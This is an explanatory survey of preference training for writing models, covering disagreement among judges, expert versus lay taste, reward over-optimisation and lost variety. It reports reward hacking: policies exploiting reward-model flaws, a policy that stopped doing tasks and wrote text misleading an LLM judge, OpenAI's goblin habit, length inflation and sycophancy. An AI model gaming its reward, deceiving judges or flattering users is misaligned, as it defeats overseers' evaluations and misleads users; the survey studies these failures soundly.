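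A single LLM judge can produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items on four tasks, one of which was picking the funnier of two jokes. In nearly all cases, the inconsistencies were too large to be random noise around one ranking. On the jokes, five of the seven models behaved like a mixture of several rankings. This doesn't prove that a model contains several tastes, because a single judge who weighs different qualities in different comparisons can also produce cycles. But a developer who replaces a crowd with one LLM judge can't assume that the judge's choices follow a single standard.

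### One choice per person hides the groups

A developer who knew that readers fell into groups could decide which group to serve, but if each person judges only one pair, the pooled choices may not reveal the groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a short proof in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If half of all readers like strangeness and the other half dislike it equally strongly, the two halves cancel out and the vote on every pair of stories is 50/50. The data look as though nobody has a preference, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

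Asking readers to pick the best of three stories can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose the stories have strangeness −1, 0 and 1, and half the readers score each story at 3 times its strangeness while the other half score it at −3 times. The plainest and strangest stories then each get about 48% of the votes and the middle one gets about 5%. If the readers had no preferences, each story would get a third. Every pair would split 50/50 in both cases.

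Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. It requires that scores are a weighted sum of known features, that the texts people see are varied enough, and that a person's taste is unrelated to which texts they get. Another solution is to collect many varied comparisons from each person, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large for a realistic reward model.

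Even for a single pair, a split vote could mean that people have lasting disagreements, that everyone is unsure, or that many people have no preference and choose only because they must. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Letting people answer "neither" shows how many have no preference, and asking the same person twice shows how much disagreement is lasting.

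In the 60/40 vote from the first example, two different judges disagree 48% of the time. If each judge has a settled opinion, no judge who is asked twice gives a different answer the second time. If every judge instead has a 60% chance of picking the conventional story each time, judges also contradict themselves 48% of the time. The gap between how often judges disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves measures lasting disagreement. This assumes that a judge's two answers are independent, but someone who remembers the story may repeat the first answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data.

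A developer can sensibly average more votes if people are just unsure, but if people really disagree, averaging erases the minority's view.

### Mixtures, distributions and personal models

One remedy is to train several models, one for each group of people. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with a version of DPO that doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It starts with several copies of a model and alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each group, based on how well that group's model predicts their choices, and retraining each model on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose there are two groups, and a person is equally likely to belong to either. If the first group's model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.8 and the second's gives it 0.4, the probability that they belong to the first group rises to 67% after one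 such choice and 89% after three.

The researchers simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, choosing phrases that suited them. Each person made only one choice. The table shows how accurately the best model for each group predicted that group's choices:

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
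| Several models, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Several models, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Group membership known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but they still did far worse than was possible when the groups were known. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people, and real datasets may be too small to provide much of the benefit.

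Even with a mixture, it's unclear what to write for a stranger whose group is unknown. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is the gap between what a group gets and what it would get from its own best model. In the personality test, this reduced the worst group's regret from 4.14 with a single model to 3.44. Shirali and colleagues instead argue for the average. They prove that some other rules, such as maximising the lowest score in any group, aren't well defined, because comparisons fix each group's scores only up to an arbitrary constant. Regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels out. But neither proof settles whether a writer should please most readers a little or make sure that no group is badly served.

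Another remedy keeps one model but has it predict a range of scores for each text. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each text an average μ and a spread σ, and replace the Bradley–Terry formula with a version of Thurstone's law:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

They tested this on chatbot data in which some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. One version of the new model predicted probabilities for a set of possible scores. When the researchers ranked responses by the bottom of each one's predicted range, the figure fell to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

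That caution makes sense for safety, where a response that some judges consider harmful is probably worth avoiding. For fiction, it would penalise stories that divide readers. A developer who wanted a few readers to love a story could use the top of the range instead. The predicted range shows that opinions differ, but not who holds which opinion.

Training a separate reward model for each person avoids combining people's tastes, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment with individual researchers. Shirali and colleagues point out that training and storing a model for every person is expensive. Each person also has to supply enough choices to train their model. A magazine that publishes one story for all its readers would still need to combine their tastes.

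### Expert and lay readers of the same texts

These methods all take the judges as given, but experts and ordinary readers can prefer different texts. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people, mostly non-experts, ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT 3.5 in that poet's style. The participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

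In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. They gave the AI poems higher ratings overall, although people who believed a poem was by an AI rated it lower. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. A reward model trained on these readers' choices would probably learn to prefer simple poems. But the study had no expert panel, so it can't show that experts would have chosen differently.

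*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) did compare the two groups. Writers with graduate training in creative writing (an MFA) and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference, values above 1 favour the AI and values below 1 favour the human writers.

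| AI text and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted models: better writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| ChatGPT trained on the author's books: closer to the style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| ChatGPT trained on the author's books: better writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the prompted models' writing. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would push a policy towards writing that the MFA-trained readers strongly rejected. When ChatGPT was trained on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages, the general readers by a wider margin.

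The gap between experts' and lay readers' judgements depends on the texts. Experts may mainly object to clichés and other habits of AI prose that lay readers don't notice or don't mind. Training a model on an author's books removes many of these habits. The expert readers had also studied in the same kind of programme as the human writers, so their preference may partly reflect a shared style.

### Is there a standard of taste?

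Whether a developer should prefer the experts' judgements depends on whether the experts are right about something or just have different preferences. Astral Codex Ten's *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste* describes this puzzle in art, where many people like work that seems obviously pretty, while a few who have studied the subject call it kitsch. The experts can usually name their criteria, but to everyone else these look like lists of pointless rules. Most critics also don't believe that beauty is an objective fact, which makes it hard to say what everyone else has got wrong.

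The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that the standard of taste is what good critics jointly conclude. He thought such critics notice real features of a work that others miss, an ability they get from practice, from comparing many works and from putting aside prejudice. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume offered lasting reputations as evidence, since readers in eighteenth-century Paris and London still admired Homer.

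Several reward-model projects rely on something like Hume's view. Meta's researchers took published authors as the standard for good writing, and Tong and colleagues treated citations as the judgement of a scientific community. If Hume is right, a reward model trained on the choices of qualified judges learns something real about the works, and averaging those choices removes individual mistakes.

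Hume accepted that even qualified judges would sometimes disagree. A reader might like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no reason to call any of these preferences a mistake. A single score can't represent that kind of disagreement.

The opposing view is that taste is plural and keeps changing as people use it. In her essay *Why We Like Things* (Asterisk, August 2026), Celine Nguyen describes how she formed her taste as a designer by spending much of her adolescence looking at posters, fashion scans and websites, and later getting feedback from colleagues and mentors. She notes that this sounds a lot like training a language model and then applying RLHF. But people learn from far less material, and much of what shapes them seems irrelevant. For example, Nguyen still orders cardamom pastries because of a former girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at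 home.

Nguyen thinks the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was too cynical in claiming that taste mainly reflects social class. She prefers Hannah Arendt's reading of Immanuel Kant, in which a person who calls something beautiful is trying to persuade others, without being able to prove it. People refine their taste by explaining it and hearing objections. The art teacher Josef Albers built this into his classes, where students criticised one another's work before he did. A labeller who clicks on the better of two stories doesn't explain the choice or hear objections to it, so the reward model's training data doesn't show how an argument might have changed the labeller's mind.

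Nguyen also argues that "good taste" is always shifting, because a style that becomes dominant usually provokes a backlash. She doesn't apply this to reward scores, but a reward model wouldn't reflect the backlash until someone retrained it, just as it keeps rewarding a metaphor that has become a cliché. Even then, retraining wouldn't restore the variety that a single score leaves out.

One of her examples is the editor Gordon Lish, a single strong judge who cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to half their intended length and helped turn a traditional writer into a groundbreaking minimalist. The critic Sven Birkerts complained that nearly all of Lish's students wrote slight, fragmented work. Lish's taste produced something new in one writer but led to a uniform style when many writers had to satisfy it.

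Researchers could test part of this dispute by having judges practise, compare more works and discuss their choices. If Hume is right, the judges should come to agree more with one another. If taste is plural, they might become more consistent in their own choices without agreeing more with anyone else. Asking each judge some questions twice, both before and after the practice, would help to distinguish these outcomes. Agreement alone wouldn't prove Hume right, however, because students of the same forceful teacher may also come to agree.

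## What happens when a model is trained to please the reward model?

A reward model's score is only an estimate of what its human judges would prefer, however well developers choose them. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that score highly by mistake. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

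The problem is older than reward models. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that researchers used to train text generators directly on measures of word overlap, such as ROUGE, and that the generators learned to produce disfluent text that scored well.

### From a rare mistake to a common one

Suppose a reward model judges ordinary stories well but scores stories with one kind of bad ending 2 points above the rest. The reference model writes such an ending once in 10,000 stories. If the developers test the reward model on random pairs of the reference model's stories, about one pair in 5,000 contains the bad ending, so the flaw lowers the measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

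Training changes how common the ending is. Ignoring differences among the other stories, the formula for the best policy gives these shares:

| KL penalty's β | Stories with the bad ending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

A reward model can therefore score almost perfectly on its test and still be wrong about nearly everything the trained policy writes. The change takes time because the algorithm can reward only outputs that the policy has produced. Hundreds of steps may pass before the policy happens to write the bad ending and gets a high reward. It then writes that ending more often and is rewarded more often.

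Random errors in a reward model do less damage. The highest-scoring of many stories is then partly good and partly lucky. When quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of the winner's lead over the average score comes from quality. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, there must be another cause, such as a feature that raises the score while making the text worse.

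### A rise and a fall, measured

Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this model's score as the true quality and called it the gold score. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model.

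They optimised either by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs, or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With each method, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept climbing.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

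best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the response is no better than an unselected one. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

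The gold score peaked higher with larger reward models and with reward models trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. The researchers tested only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger policies don't exploit a reward model more.

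### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Newer reward models still have this problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, reached with each reward model.

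That peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to this quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, the logarithm itself fitted almost as well, but faster kinds of growth fitted much worse.

The researchers' theory explains why the returns diminish. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, so a developer using it can't do better than picking the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random responses is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations better than a typical one. That limit is 3.7 for a thousand responses and only 5.3 for a million.

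The theory also suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows during training should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they haven't tested this rule in reinforcement learning because they only selected or reweighted existing responses.

Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for quality. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews earlier findings, notes that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion under these methods. But it also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit a badly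 specified reward.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of an exploited reward in ChatGPT, in which the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Staff first noticed this in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

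The habit was stronger in GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions were to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

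The instructions could explain some playfulness, but not why the habit grew from model to model. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

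Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. According to OpenAI, a habit learned in one setting can carry over to others, and its own data made this worse. Some of the model's outputs became examples for later training by imitation, so the next model learned the habit too. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

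OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talking about such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

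OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward. It could have been a reward model trained on human preference pairs, an LLM judge with a description of the personality, or something else, so the case isn't evidence that people preferred goblins. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" can be charming. The problem was repetition, as with the cloakroom metaphor described earlier.

### When the gold standard is fooled too

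Generative reward models often match human choices better than models that only give a score, so they might also be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Yale, tested this using the design of Gao and colleagues, with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

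Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then collapsing. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it.

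With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The most successful policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had stopped doing the tasks. It instead produced text that misled the judge into treating a non-answer as an excellent response. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them used this strategy.

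The gold judge already had instructions to mark down outputs crafted to get a high score. This strategy still worked after the researchers added rules against it, and it also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy, a small model, scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs scored 90.8%, also by misleading the judge.

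The policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't do as well on the benchmark, so training doesn't always produce such an effective strategy. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But the experiment reveals a weakness in the design it borrowed. A person reading the outputs could see that they were worthless, yet the gold score never fell, so by that measure alone the reasoning judges had solved over-optimisation. The same caution applies to any result in which a language model both supplies the reward and measures the improvement.

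How well a judge agreed with the gold judge beforehand was a poor guide to what happened in training. Agreement here is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
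| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but training against it failed. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential. Developers who want to match human taste rarely have access to people's reasoning, because most preference datasets contain only their choices.

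### Length

Most exploited features are more ordinary than this. One is length, which labellers already favoured in the 2020 summary experiment. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B against a reward model using GRPO increased its average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

Developers have known for years that reward models tend to favour longer answers, and some have corrected for this too strongly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that scored only correctness would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not it was padded.

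None of the five did. An older model favoured padding. It often chose padded correct answers but did no better than chance on unpadded ones. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, erred the other way and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A policy trained against them would presumably learn to be terse. Essays and stories have no correct answer to hold fixed, so it would be much harder to tell whether a reward model was penalising padding or detail in them.

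### Flattery

Reward models can also learn to favour agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The older model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

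Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes sycophancy worse. When a user states a false belief, a response can agree with the user or correct them. Light training makes agreement more common if agreeing responses score higher on average. With heavier training, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can be enough to make agreement more common, even if correcting responses score higher on average.

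A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.5 points higher, which corresponds to 62% of judges preferring them. The best policy agrees 65% of the time if β is 0.25 and 97% of the time if β is 0.1. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, the same bias has a much smaller effect.

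To see how common such biases are, the researchers took many prompts containing a user's mistake and generated, for each one, 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling amplified the reward model's existing preference, selecting agreement more often on those prompts and correction more often on the others.

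The bias may come from judges who prefer a supportive answer or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, though they haven't tested this. The bias is a particular problem for a reward meant to encourage insight, because giving insight may require telling someone that their premise is wrong.

### KL penalties

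In the opening example, a strong KL penalty (β = 1) kept the bad ending rare, but such a penalty also holds back good outputs that are rare.

The penalty showed little further benefit in experiments. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Stopping early helps only if developers know when to stop, and outside such experiments they have no gold score to monitor. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the gold score collapsed at every strength.

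Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the starting model writes some worthless output once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward without doing better work, at a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.08.

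The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this argument doesn't apply to them. The result is therefore more a warning about future rewards than an explanation of the declines above. Less extreme errors can still do harm if they are connected to quality, as when padding raises an essay's score but makes the essay worse.

### Fresh comparisons

New judgements of the current policy's outputs correct the reward model's mistakes that training uncovers. When 69% of stories have the bad ending, 43% of random pairs contain exactly one story with it, so the judges' choices would soon show that they dislike it. Judges would hardly ever have seen that ending in the original comparisons.

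*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and the problem never disappeared. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original policy, although this left less room for the policy to improve.

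In these simulations, the gold model's judgements were correct by definition. When people are the judges, new comparisons can fix only the faults that they notice and dislike. If they prefer flattery, another round of comparisons will train the reward model to score it highly again.

### Groups of reward models

If one reward model overrates an output by chance, others may not, so developers can average the scores of several models or use the lowest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging works when the models' errors have no common direction. The shortfall in quality then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the models share a bias, the policy will fit that bias even if developers add more models.

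Reward models are likely to share biases, because they often learn from the same data and start from similar language models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports several exploits that groups of reward models failed to prevent, although the groups reduced exploitation overall. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on school mathematics problems received its reward from several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had evidently learned something that raised its reward from all the evaluators without making its answers correct.

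### Style controls

When developers know which feature a policy is exploiting, they can remove it from the reward. In the project where responses doubled in length, researchers also tried rescaling the rewards within each group to discourage needless length. The average response then stayed at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score, assigned by an LLM judge, still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model. A scalar reward model computes its score from a list of numbers. They averaged this list over padded answers and over concise ones, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. Removing that direction from every list reduced the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same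 method reduced an unfair penalty on answers that admit uncertainty. It didn't work for flattery, because whenever it reduced the models' preference for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, it also reduced their preference for agreeing with a right one or made the models worse in some other way.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that subtracting the right amount stops training from increasing agreement while changing the policy as little as possible. The method depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy could learn to fool, and they haven't tried it in training.

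Controlling one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted points for every token it wrote. Responses shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither had changed in training without the length penalty. A likely reason is that phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" use tokens and already get lower scores from reward models, so they are the easiest thing to cut.

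The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the fix had worked. Removing sales language from research ideas, or rewarding stories with rubrics fitted to expert writing, could have similar side effects on unmeasured features.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can reliably distinguish a successful fix from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every text is known. The outcome depends on the outputs the policy produces after training, and a fixed set may not contain them. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the results. They surveyed 30 published fixes, and none came with enough of these measurements to show that it had worked.

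## Does preference training make a model's work less original?

A policy can lose variety even if the reward model scores every output correctly, unlike over-optimisation, which happens because some scores are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each ask for a story about a lighthouse. One policy writes 1,000 different stories that all score 2.0, and another writes one of those stories 1,000 times. Both get an average reward of 2.0, because the reward model scores each story on its own. Only the KL penalty in the training objective depends on how the policy spreads its probabilities, and it only keeps the policy near the reference model.

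Varied work isn't necessarily original, because originality depends on how the work compares with what came before. A policy could write 1,000 different stories that all use old plots. It could also repeat one story with a new plot, but the plot would soon stop being original.

### Small gaps in score

Under the KL-penalised solution, each output's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), up to a constant. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another gives:

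odds of A over B after training = odds before × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

A reward gap of 1 between responses A and B means that 73% of judges prefer A. With the KL penalty β at 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of producing A rather than B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even a gap of 0.1, where judges split 52.5 to 47.5, multiplies those odds by 2.7.

When there are many possible outputs, preference training generally narrows the range a model uses. Suppose the reference model uses 100 plots equally often, and their scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Judges would choose the best plot over a middling one only 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy uses the top ten plots for 64% of its stories and the bottom fifty for under 1%. Real training may stop well short of this solution, but it pushes in this direction.

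### A preference for familiar text

If two outputs have equal scores, the formula leaves their odds alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a second cause that operates even between equally good outputs. They suggest that judges tend to favour familiar text, and they use the reference model's probability as a measure of familiarity. The reward then has two parts:

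r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality and α is the strength of the bias. In the solution, the second part becomes exp(α log π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains π_ref(y) once, so the powers add:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. Cubing those probabilities yields 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to 77% and 23%. The effect is much larger for rare answers. If one answer starts at 60% and another at 1%, the odds between them rise from 60:1 to 216,000:1. The bias penalizes improbable answers, which should worry anyone who defines an original idea as an improbable one.

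Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The response rated more helpful tended to be the one to which a base model (a model trained only to predict text) assigned a higher probability. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

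These values of α can't be used directly in the exponent 1 + α/β. The researchers estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is 200 times as large for a 200-token answer. The estimates therefore show the direction of the bias but not how much it sharpens a policy.

Two equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organised response may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and preferring it is hardly a bias. In four more datasets, where the researchers couldn't hold even correctness fixed, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Most of this data concerns chatbot answers and summaries. Readers of fiction may value familiarity less, or value familiar wording but not familiar plots.

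### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and sampled 50 responses per request from each model. They compared the responses' embeddings on a scale where 1 means the same. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

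Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Random pairs of responses to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that between 20% and 32% of them also exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the sameness.

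In a well-known example from Jiang and colleagues, models asked for a metaphor about time gave two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 responses, some of which offered several images. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images were rarer. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowd workers, but abandoned it because they suspected that most of them had used a language model.

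*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking models for single words and counting exact matches. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 20 categories for which psychologists had recorded people's first answers, the most popular answer made up an average of 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the people's. The comparison is inexact because the people were American students from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, but a wider population would probably have varied more. The study also tested only one-word answers, which are very different from stories.

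### Which stage of training removes the variety?

None of these comparisons isolates preference training. An early experiment in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) came closer. People wrote essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written alone. The model's contributions caused this, since the text that people wrote themselves was as varied as before. But InstructGPT had been trained on example answers as well as on preferences.

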